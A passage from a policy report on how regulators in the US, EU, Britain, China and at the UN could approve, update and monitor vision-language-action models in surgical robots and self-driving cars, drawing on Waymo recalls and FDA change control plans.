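Shadow deployment exposes patients to no risk from the model and could reveal a policy that aims for the wrong organ. But like any open-loop test, it couldn't show how the policy recovers after its own grasp slips. The FDA says that not every generative device would need a prospective study, but a policy that moves instruments would almost certainly need one.

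Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this approach, arguing that studies before sale test only one version of a model and can bankrupt small companies. The argument is stronger for software whose errors a clinician can correct than for a surgical robot's gripper, because monitoring would detect a torn artery only after a patient had been hurt.

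### A confidential file on the foundation model

Surgical robot makers may well build on another company's model, as users of NVIDIA's GR00T-H would. The maker might then know little about the model's training data, and the developer might not want to reveal it. The FDA has suggested a solution called a Foundation Model Device Master File. The developer would voluntarily send the agency a confidential file, which device makers could cite in their own submissions with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer, compared this in MedTech Dive to the way a manufacturer of drug capsules can tell the FDA how it makes them without telling the drug company.

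According to Hall Render, the file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its safety guardrails and the developer's commitments about updates. Several device makers could cite the same file instead of each compiling the information themselves.

The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The maker would still have to prove that its own device is safe and effective, and the FDA would evaluate the finished product instead of the foundation model alone. This is the right approach for a VLA model, because a file on the original network would contain little evidence of how the model pulls on tissue once it has been adapted to a particular robot and task.

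### Europe

In the European Union, makers of all but the lowest-risk devices must apply to a notified body, an organisation designated by a national authority to assess devices. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of some older devices have until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on the class. They lose this extra time if they significantly change the device's design or purpose, so they would lose it by adding a VLA function to an older robot.

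Autonomy can raise the class in Europe too. Rule 22 of the regulation puts a powered treatment device in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. Its examples are closed-loop systems and automated defibrillators. A policy that examines tissue and decides how to pull it might fit this description, although a maker could argue that recognising a gallbladder is not a diagnosis. Class III devices normally need a clinical investigation.

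The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes any AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if a notified body has to assess that device. The maker will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, give users adequate instructions, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These duties were due to apply to such products from 2 August 2027, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 August 2028.

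The Act also requires human oversight. The University of Verona's *Workshop at ICRA 2024* (2024), on autonomy in robotic surgery, took this to mean continuous supervision by someone who can stop or modify what the robot does. The Act itself is somewhat more flexible, since it ties the degree of oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context, but a gripper inside a patient would probably need the same supervision. The Act also calls for a way to halt the system in a safe state, so a stop button that leaves tissue under tension might not be enough. It mentions automation bias too, which gives makers a further reason to test the supervising surgeon as well as the robot.

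The EU's medical device law and AI Act overlap. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed reducing the overlap by no longer applying the Act's duties for high-risk systems directly to medical devices. Even if lawmakers agree, similar requirements could still apply to surgical robots through device law.

### A probable submission for a grasping function

No regulator has published requirements for a VLA grasping function, so the requirements below are inferred from the rules and proposals above. The example is a robot that grasps and lifts the gallbladder when the surgeon asks, while the surgeon watches.

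In the US, a De Novo request looks like the most realistic route for such a narrow function. A 510(k) would be difficult because no cleared robot appears to use a general learned policy to pull on tissue. The FDA might require premarket approval if it thought special controls could not manage the risk. A force limit outside the model could make that much less likely, since the FDA could make it a special control.

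The maker would do well to ask the FDA before designing its studies. Under the agency's Pre-Submission process, it could describe the function and its planned tests and get written feedback within about 70 days. Before operating on the first patients, it would probably need an investigational device exemption, which is permission to study an unapproved device that poses a significant risk. The final submission might then contain the following:

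| Part | Probable content |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Lifting the gallbladder in adults without severe inflammation, with named instruments and a surgeon at the controls |
| Description of the model | The exact version, its training data and how it was adapted to this robot |
| Bench tests | Force, position and stopping time, including with worn instruments and a partly blocked camera |
| Tests of the policy | Repeated runs, reworded orders, unsafe orders and unusual anatomy |
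| Animal study | Injuries during the operation and in the following days |
| Human factors study | Deliberate errors, to count how many surgeons miss and how many safe lifts they stop |
| Clinical study | Injuries and takeovers, compared with lifts that surgeons control by hand |
| Labelling and training | When not to use the function, and practice at taking over |
| Plan for later changes | Which updates the maker wants to install without a new submission |

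The clinical study would probably cost the most, and its size would depend on what the maker claims. Ruling out even a small rise in complications could take thousands of patients. The FDA might accept a smaller study if the maker measured force in every lift and the independent limit had already passed its tests.

The maker could also reduce the risk by having the robot display its intended grasp and path and wait for the surgeon's approval. This would bring the function closer to giving advice, and the surgeon could catch a wrong target before the gripper touched anything. Approval would not prevent the tissue from slipping or starting to tear during the lift, so the force limit and takeover tests would still be necessary.

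A broader claim, such as grasping and lifting any tissue in the abdomen on request, would need evidence for the bowel, liver and blood vessels as well as the gallbladder. Special controls would also be harder to write, because a force that is safe for one organ may tear another. Regulators would then be much more likely to require premarket approval.

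## What would road regulators require?

In Europe, Britain and China, a carmaker needs an authority's permission before it can sell a car that drives without a supervising human. In the United States, the carmaker itself certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and no federal standard yet covers how well the software drives. None of these places appears to have a rule written for vision-language-action models, so a carmaker using one would have to show that its car meets more general requirements.

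The rules below concern cars at SAE level 3 and above. Driver assistance systems such as Tesla's fall under separate rules.

Under type approval, an authority must examine and approve one example of a vehicle or system before the maker can sell others built to the same design. Under self-certification, the regulator acts after sale, by investigating defects and seeking recalls. The difference matters less for brakes, because both kinds of regulator can check stopping distance against a numerical limit. US law sets no such limit for driving software, so a poor driving policy could reach the road before any federal official had examined it.

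### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for the first global rules on automated driving. The same rules appear in UN Regulation 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's type approvals, and in Global Technical Regulation 26, under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without type approval, such as the US. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the vote under the 1958 agreement was unanimous, with more than half of the 62 parties taking part.

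Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the 62 parties six months to object. The regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them, at least 13, object, which is very unlikely after a unanimous vote.

The global technical regulation has no direct effect on any country's roads. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party should start a process to adopt some or all of it, and must explain in writing if it can't. The US voted in favour, but that vote alone places no duty on American carmakers.

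Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules start at level 3. Their provisions for a person who takes over on request only make sense if level 3 is included, although NHTSA has described the rules as covering levels 4 and 5.

The maker has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists four main requirements in *ADS* (2026). The last column shows what each might mean for a VLA model.

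| Requirement | What the maker provides | Difficulty for a VLA model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Company processes for finding and controlling risks, open to audit | The processes must also cover training data and any model bought from a supplier |
| Tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads | Results from all three settings | The simulator has to produce realistic camera images, and one run of each test is not enough |
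| Safety case | An argument that the system can safely perform the entire driving task | There are no separate perception and planning modules to test |
| Monitoring in service | Reports on safety after the cars go on sale | The maker may be unable to say why the model failed |

The regulation does not set a death rate or a required number of test miles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group as saying that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This is reasonable, since no maker could drive enough miles before sale to establish a death rate, but it leaves a lot to the approving authority's judgement. If one authority accepts a weak argument about passing parked vans, the other countries applying the regulation would normally have to recognise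 the approval.

The competent and careful driver is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, but less exact. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs describes it as a general, technology-neutral comparison and lets each maker explain how it applies the idea. One maker might model a reference driver with a set reaction time, then check that its car avoids every crash that driver would. Another might list good behaviours, such as never entering the oncoming lane without a clear view. Under the proposal, neither approach would count as better, so two cars could meet the same standard on very different evidence.

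Much of the detail is unsettled. In papers from autumn 2026 that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, Britain points out that some requirements have no matching assessment, and vice versa. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want clearer rules on handing control back to a person. If there is too little time to do this safely, they want the car to put itself in a lower-risk state, such as a stop on the shoulder. Official guidance on interpreting the regulation is due to be adopted in March 2027, about two months after the regulation takes effect, so the earliest applicants may have to work from a draft.

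In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomes the rules but describes them as the start of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

### The European Union and Britain

The EU had its own rules four years earlier. Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles and cars that park themselves. It originally applied only to small series, which for cars means up to 1,500 of each type a year. Its opening text, on EUR-Lex, lists elements similar to those in the later UN regulation: a safety management system, traffic scenarios, checks on simulation results and reporting from vehicles in use.

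The EU regulation suggests an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, by the failure-free formula. A thousand cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years to drive that long. The target can guide the design of a safety case, but no maker could confirm it on the road before approval.

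UN Regulation 185 also covers level 3 automation and is recognised outside the EU, so makers planning to sell in several regions will probably prefer it. Neither regulation permits self-driving on every street, because traffic law remains national. A maker with an approved car could still need a change in the law, or a local permit, before running a driverless service.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI do not apply directly to vehicles covered by EU type-approval law. Instead, the European Commission must take those duties into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The duties could therefore apply directly to a network in a surgical robot but not to the same network in a car.

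Britain is also a party to the 1958 agreement, so UN approval can cover the vehicle itself. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a second step, authorisation, in which the government decides whether the car can drive itself safely and legally on British roads. A company must take responsibility for how the car drives, and a service with nobody able to take over the driving also needs a licensed operator. The government planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027 and to offer permits for pilot passenger services before then.

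The Act requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and at making road safety better overall than it would be without those cars. The first aim closely matches the UN benchmark. The second could matter if, for example, a driverless service drew passengers away from trains, because the extra car journeys might cause more crashes even if each car drove carefully.

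The British test's requirement to drive "legally" may be a particular problem for a VLA model. A policy that learns by imitating human drivers can also learn habits such as driving slightly above the speed limit or rolling through a stop sign. It could match the recordings closely and still fail this requirement.

### China

China also requires permission before sale, and it has introduced automated driving through limited pilots. Four ministries opened a national pilot for levels 3 and 4 in November 2023. In December 2025, the industry ministry granted the first conditional level 3 permits, to one car model from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand. The permits allowed the Changan car to drive itself in congested traffic at up to 50 kilometres an hour on specified roads in Chongqing, and the Arcfox at up to 80 on specified roads in Beijing. Such a narrow permit suits a driving model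 with little road evidence, because the maker has to argue that the car is safe for only a few roads and one type of traffic.

On 26 June 2026, Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported that China's forthcoming mandatory national standards would build on the UN rules and add more detailed requirements for levels 3 and 4. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), published the same day by the state news site China.org.cn, reported that officials had finished the draft and it was going through approval. The draft sets minimum safety levels for the different grades of automation, adds training and information for users, and introduces standardised test scenarios.

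Standard scenarios make it easier to compare cars and harder for a maker to cover up poor performance with a persuasive document. But a developer can train a learned policy on the published scenarios until it passes them all. If the test always puts the van in the same place, a pass shows little about how the car would handle a van parked on a bend. Testers would need to vary the scenarios and keep some of them secret.

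Li Auto's VLA model is a driver-assistance system, so its use in customers' cars does not mean that China has approved a VLA model to drive unsupervised.

### Self-certification in the United States

NHTSA enforces the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights, mirrors and airbags. A carmaker certifies that its vehicles comply and can then sell them. If a car has a steering wheel, pedals and everything else the standards require, its maker needs no federal approval for the software that drives it, even if that software is a VLA model.

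Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, needed an exemption from NHTSA because its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. Waymo's current fleet does not need one, according to TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA let Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year commercially for two years. This was the first such exemption for a passenger vehicle without manual driving controls, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*.

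The exemption notice from NHTSA (2026) covers parts of eight standards: windscreen defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, window glass and two standards on protecting occupants. To grant the exemption, the agency had to find that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies with the standards. None of the eight covers whether the software can judge a gap in traffic.

The conditions go much further than the list of standards. Baker Donelson, a law firm, describes the main ones:

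- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times.
- The vehicles may not operate in adverse weather or carry children under eight alone.
- Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases.
- It must report each month on events such as lane departures and traffic citations.
- NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop if it finds an imminent safety risk.

NHTSA can also tighten or relax the operating terms as the technology changes, through what it calls operational authorisations. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that fixed terms were a poor fit for driverless vehicles because a small, low-speed service may later grow into a very different one.

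These conditions would suit a VLA model well. A weather restriction would keep the car out of dense fog, which substantially shifted Alpamayo R1's planned paths, and reports on lane departures could reveal bad driving before anyone was hurt. But the level of federal scrutiny depends more on the car's controls than on its driving. Zoox accepted the conditions because it wanted to leave out the steering wheel. A company that put less reliable software in an ordinary car would not need the exemption or have to accept its conditions.

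This gap could widen. NHTSA has proposed changing the standards on gear displays, wipers, defrosting, tyre labels and brakes to suit cars without manual controls, and it plans to change several more. The agency notes in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that individual exemptions may then be unnecessary. The conditions attached to those exemptions would also disappear, and a standard for the driving itself might not be ready to replace them.

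### Planned federal rules

NHTSA began work on such standards on 10 March 2026. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, expects the first ones by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029, according to Aletihad (2026), an Emirati newspaper. NHTSA is also funding a $5 million research consortium to gather data for the standards. If the consortium takes its full three years, it will finish after January 2029.

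Federal law requires these standards to be practicable, to use objective terms and to have objective test procedures. This will make it hard to copy the UN approach, because two competent assessors can disagree about a safety case. A track test is more objective, but a VLA model can behave differently on two runs of the same test. A policy that fails 5% of its attempts to drive around a parked van would pass a single-run test 95% of the time, but would complete 20 runs without failure only 36% of the time. A fair standard would therefore have to state how many runs the car makes and how many failures it may have.

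A House committee's draft of the BUILD 250 Act, released on 18 May 2026, would require makers of automated commercial vehicles to make a safety case showing that their vehicles are at least as safe as comparable vehicles with human drivers. The safety case would describe the hardware and software, the operational design domain, the tests, cybersecurity and monitoring. A summary of the draft by the law firm Baker Donelson does not mention training data or the origin of a model. The firm says that efforts in Congress appear to have stalled.

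NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, for the first time since 2017. A summary by GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible topics, including safety cases, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. None is specific to learned driving systems. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

### California's permits

States control who may operate vehicles on their roads. In California, a company must obtain three permits in turn from the Department of Motor Vehicles, for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. To charge passengers, it also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, so the federal exemption alone does not let Zoox charge fares in San Francisco.

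To get a deployment permit, the maker certifies that it has tested the vehicles and has concluded from the results that they are safe for public roads. That judgement is still largely the maker's own, but the department can refuse, restrict or suspend the permit. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023.

The staged permits would suit a VLA developer because testing with a safety driver produces closed-loop results on real streets before the developer has to show that the car can drive alone.

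California's role may shrink because NHTSA wants a single national standard to replace what it calls a patchwork of rules. A federal standard generally overrides a different state standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance, though states would keep their powers over matters such as licensing and traffic law.

### Language, written reasoning and general-purpose models

The rules described so far set requirements for outcomes, company processes or equipment. They don't appear to set any for instructions in ordinary language, a model's written reasoning or the use of a general-purpose base model. UN experts are still discussing whether learned systems need their own provisions. In October 2026, Japan proposed a way to examine end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, Japan is concerned that there is limited insight into how these systems decide, and that it is difficult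 to reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident. It proposes to identify the issues first, then discuss possible requirements, and only then consider amendments.

A general duty to drive safely still covers how the car responds to passenger instructions. If a passenger tells the car to overtake a van while another car is coming, an authority could ask how the car would respond and reject a safety case that lacks a good answer. But someone at the authority has to think of the question. The UN group's list of future work includes external signals, remote assistance and handing over control, but not free-form passenger instructions.

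A maker might offer the model's written reasoning to address the concerns that Japan raises. An investigator could read the text after a crash, but an authority that accepted it as a record of the cause could blame the wrong fault. Before accepting the text, the authority should ask for evidence that changing its meaning changes the car's path.

A carmaker might buy the base model from a supplier such as NVIDIA, which raises the question of who is responsible for it. UN experts are considering whether a supplier could get separate approval for a driving system, as suppliers of lights and tyres already do. A British paper, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, notes that separate approval would avoid reassessing the same system for every car. It also warns that the supplier might withhold information, that the requirements are hard to divide, and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

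Separate approval of a VLA model could cover the supplier's processes and training records, like the FDA's proposed confidential file on a foundation model. This approval should not replace tests in the finished car, because the controller and the vehicle also affect how well the car drives.

A separate UN group is writing a reference document on AI in vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a draft lists transformers and generative AI among the main approaches, and that the document is due to reach the World Forum in June 2027. It may give authorities a shared vocabulary, but it is not a requirement for approval.

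### Technology-neutral rules or specific ones

Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, welcomed the UN regulation's "technology neutral and use-case agnostic approach". In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), he argues that shared requirements will prevent fragmented national rules and improve safety. There are other good reasons for neutrality. A pedestrian suffers the same injury whichever kind of software caused it, so a modular car should not get an easier test. Technology-specific rules also date quickly, and a maker could avoid a rule for "vision-language-action models" by removing the language input and keeping the rest of the network.

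Nobody can measure the most important outcomes before a car is sold, so authorities have to rely on indirect evidence. This is a weakness of a technology-neutral standard because the value of that evidence depends on the technology, and an assessor applying the same rule to different cars needs to know that. For a modular car, a low rate of missed pedestrians in the perception module is useful evidence. A VLA model may have no such module, and a low displacement error is a poor substitute.

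The Netherlands has proposed a middle course, an audited AI management system. It would cover data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that it would avoid test procedures specific to AI products. An audit could catch a company that trains on unchecked data. But a careful company can still produce a model that misreads red lights, and auditing the company's procedures would not show how often that happens.

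A better solution would be to attach requirements to what a system does or what its maker claims, instead of how engineers built it. They might look like this:

| If | The maker should |
|---|---|
| The car accepts instructions in ordinary language | Test the same instruction in scenes where it is safe and scenes where it is dangerous |
| The car can respond differently to identical inputs | Repeat each test and report every result |
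| The safety case relies on the model's explanations | Show that the path follows their meaning |
| Another company supplied the trained model | Give the authority access to that company's training and test records |

These rules would be neutral in that any system with the same feature would face the same test. They would also still apply if the architecture changed. Regulators could issue them as guidance first and make them binding once they knew which tests worked.

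The UN group responsible for the next phase could take this route. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group's proposed mandate requires performance-based, technology-neutral rules and that its work list includes end-to-end AI. The group plans to hold its first meeting in The Hague from 7 December 2026 and must deliver draft amendments by January 2029. A company that applies for approval of a VLA model before then will probably have to agree on much of the evidence with a single authority.

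## What happens when the model is retrained or its performance drifts?

Approval rests mainly on tests of one version of a model. Retraining produces a different network, and earlier results apply to it only if the maker can show that the relevant behaviour has not changed. Performance can also drift when nobody changes the network, because instruments wear, hospitals adopt new techniques and cities alter their roads. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a hospital that has no audits and discovers only after a patient is harmed that its AI tool has got worse.

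### Why a small update can have wide effects

Suppose the tissue-lifting robot often loses its grip on slippery gallbladders, so engineers train it on 200 more recordings of them. A VLA network uses the same parameters $\theta$ for every movement. If training changes them by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the output for any other image $x$ changes by roughly

$$f_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(x) - f_\theta(x) \approx J(x)\,\Delta\theta,$$

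where $J(x)$ measures how sensitive that output is to each parameter. Training chooses $\Delta\theta$ to improve lifts of slippery gallbladders. Nothing keeps the change small for a scarred gallbladder unless the training data or method also protects that case.

Fine-tuning can severely damage a model's performance. *RECALL* (2026) describes VLA models fine-tuned only on new recordings of a robot recovering from failures. On a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the best model from one such dataset succeeded 28.4% of the time overall, far below the original. It succeeded 56.4% of the time on tasks outside the new data and 0.4% of the time on the tasks the new data was meant to improve. Mixing the original training data back in preserved the old skills and improved the new ones.

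Fine-tuning can also erase what a model learned from the web. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), a vision-language model's score on a test of identifying objects in pictures fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training on robot movements alone. Guessing would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers and may still have been able to recognise objects. Adding an equal amount of general visual data did not prevent the decline. *Actions as Language* (2025) notes that finding the right mix of data takes many training runs and real-world tests.

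*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports much less forgetting than these experiments did, with VLA models losing little when they learned one task after another by reinforcement learning. This result depended on several conditions together, including a large pretrained model, and removing any one of them brought the forgetting back. An assessor therefore needs to know the method the maker used to retrain the model as well as the data.

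Most of these measurements come from general-purpose robots, but there is at least one clear example from driving. When Sun, Luo and colleagues retrained their RefineDrive policy to maximise its NAVSIM score, the score rose but collisions became more common. Retraining can also introduce new faults without changing the collision rate. If two versions each pass 950 of 1,000 test scenes, the new one may have fixed 30 failures and introduced 30 others. The maker should run both versions on the same scenes, several times each, and examine every scene in which the new version does worse.

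Replacing the base model, or backbone, is a bigger change. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes swapping parts between versions of a model trained on successive tasks. A newer backbone worked poorly with the older action module because the backbone's internal representations had shifted, although much of its knowledge survived. A surgical robot company that installed a supplier's new backbone would therefore have to retrain the action module too, effectively creating a new policy.

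Earlier tests of the motors, measurements of how much force tissue tolerates, and verification of a separate force limit remain valid after any retraining, as long as what they cover stays the same.

### The FDA's change control plan

A predetermined change control plan lets a device maker get permission for changes in advance. The maker submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises it, the maker can make the listed changes without a new submission. According to Covington, the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. The examples below are illustrative.

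| Part | Content | Example for the tissue-lifting robot |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned | Retrain on more gallbladder lifts with the same instruments |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will develop, test and release each change | Repeat all force, grasping and refusal tests, with pass marks fixed in advance |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes | Fewer slips, but possible new errors on scarred tissue |

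A plan cannot change what the device is for, so it couldn't extend the robot from gallbladder to bowel surgery or allow it to operate without a surgeon watching. The FDA also expects changes to be specific enough to test. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance explains when a modification still needs a new submission.

Retraining a surgical policy could fit such a plan if the change were narrow, but the impact assessment would be difficult. Engineers can list the functions affected by a change to a conventional program, but retraining a VLA network might alter any movement, so the protocol would have to retest the whole function each time. Such retesting is practical on silicone and on tissue from a butcher. If each new version also needed an animal study, the plan would reduce the maker's paperwork but would not reduce testing by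 much.

A supplier's changes are harder to plan for because the device maker doesn't control them. Covington reports that the FDA has asked how makers could detect and respond to updates to another company's foundation model, for example through contracts and technical controls. A robot that depends on a model in the cloud could behave differently from one operation to the next if the supplier changes the model without notice. A robot that runs its own stored copy avoids this problem.

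### UN Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, covers vehicle software updates in places that apply it, including the EU, Britain and Japan. It requires the carmaker to run a software update management system, which an authority audits and certifies for up to three years. The maker must record which software each car has and check that an update is compatible with it. If a wireless update fails, the car must be able to restore the old software or enter a safe state.

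The maker must assess whether each update affects a system that an authority has approved. An update to the radio normally would not. If an update does affect the approval, the maker must ask the authority for an extension or a new approval. The approved software's identification number then changes, so an inspector can check which version a car has.

Regulation 156 controls how a carmaker manages updates, but it sets no minimum standard for driving performance and has no equivalent of the FDA's advance permission. Retraining a VLA driving model would almost always affect the approved system, since it could alter any manoeuvre. But a full reassessment each time would delay urgent safety fixes. Carmakers and authorities could follow the FDA's approach by agreeing in advance on the tests for routine retraining.

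The United States has no comparable federal approval step for updates to driving software.

### A recall that began with an update

Waymo's 2025 school-bus recall shows how an update can cause a failure in a part of the system that engineers did not mean to change. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Afterward, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly register that it was blocking the bus and drive on.

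NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, gives most of these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the faulty release, which reached most cars in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slowed to 5 miles an hour, then went past a bus whose stop arm was still out |
| October | Engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause; NHTSA opened its own investigation on the 17th |
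| 30 October | A company safety committee decided on an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installed the fix in all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

The fix took eight weeks from the first known event. Waymo reported no collisions and 12 traffic citations. Its field monitoring had recorded the first event even though it drew no citation. This is a good reason to monitor behaviour as well as crashes.

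But Waymo cars continued to pass school buses after the software fix. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car stopped correctly and asked a remote assistant whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus. The software fix could not have prevented this error, because the remote assistant made it.

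In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was released (Reuters, in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The review does not establish that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

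Waymo's engineers could trace the fault to a change in how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, but a VLA developer might discover only that the new network passes school buses more often than the old one. The obvious remedy is to retrain on more recordings of school buses, but that update could also have side effects.

### What to record and when to restrict use

An investigator needs to reconstruct what the system did and why. In the school-bus case, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for the software version, video from at least 30 seconds before each violation, the car's planned paths, its predictions of other road users' movements, and any exchange with remote assistants. It also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to tell whether ten violations represent a high or low failure rate.

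A VLA model may not produce separate predictions of other road users' movements, so its maker should log everything needed to rerun the decision: the camera images, the instruction, the model version, any written reasoning and the random noise it used to generate the movement. The log should also show what the safety layer changed. A surgical log would also include the force applied, the surgeon's interventions and the patient's condition over the following days, since an injured bile duct may not cause symptoms until after the operation.

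After release, the maker keeps testing the safety case with safety performance indicators based on these records. When a measurement crosses the threshold tied to a claim, the maker has to act. The thresholds below are examples, and real ones would depend on the safety case.

| Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Car passes a stopped school bus | One confirmed event | Avoid school bus routes at pick-up times until engineers find the cause |
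| Emergency braking per 1,000 kilometres | Twice the previous version's rate | Return to the previous version |
| Lifts that reach 80% of the force limit | More than one in 100 | Slow the robot and review recent lifts |
| Surgeon takeovers at one hospital | Well above other hospitals | Suspend use there and check cameras and instruments |
| Serious injury linked to a lift | One | Suspend use everywhere until investigators report |

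Takeovers may be rare because surgeons have stopped paying attention, so the maker should also review a random sample of lifts in which nobody intervened.

Restricting the operational design domain is usually faster than correcting the model. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40-mile-an-hour road and slowed down but did not stop. That same day, Waymo restricted operation where flooding was likely while it worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

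Lifting a restriction requires stronger evidence. Waymo restricted freeway driving in May 2026 after seven of its cars entered freeway lanes closed for construction. It updated the software in June and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 5 November, three cars entered another closed construction zone, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California then barred the company's driverless cars from state freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo later recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over their handling of closed freeway lanes and police hand signals.

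### What regulators hear about

Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, companies must report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Since the June 2025 amendments, they have had five days to report the most serious, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. The order covers crashes, so companies need not report a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Police, bus cameras and the company's own monitoring have to detect such incidents.

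Makers of surgical robots must normally tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. Hospitals also have reporting duties, but individual surgeons generally don't. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) found 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. These figures can't give an injury rate because many events go unreported, the reports often leave the cause unclear, and the database does not record how many operations went well.

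A learned policy would make under-reporting more likely. If a gripper tears tissue while the motors and software work as designed, a surgeon may record an ordinary complication instead of a device malfunction. If the surgeon stops an error in time, it may not be reported. Automatic logs would help, provided the maker has to share them. Hashimoto and colleagues also suggest that surgical societies use their existing multi-hospital databases to look for drift, which could reveal a problem too rare for one hospital to notice.

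### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI raised the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring. Arnold & Porter says this monitoring could include repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' reviews of sampled cases and checks for declining performance. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that existing FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this.

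There is a strong case for accepting less testing before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards when delay also leads to deaths. No feasible trial before sale can detect very rare injuries, and a long trial of a stroke robot would leave some patients without a treatment that could have helped them. Monitoring also covers later versions of the model, which the original trial could not have tested.

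The main objection is that the first patients bear the risk of whatever the maker has not yet discovered. How many are hurt depends heavily on the size of the release and the speed of the response. Suppose the maker withdraws a robot after $k$ serious injuries, but takes $D$ days to do so. With $m$ lifts a day and an injury rate of $p$, the expected total is about

$$k + p\,m\,D.$$

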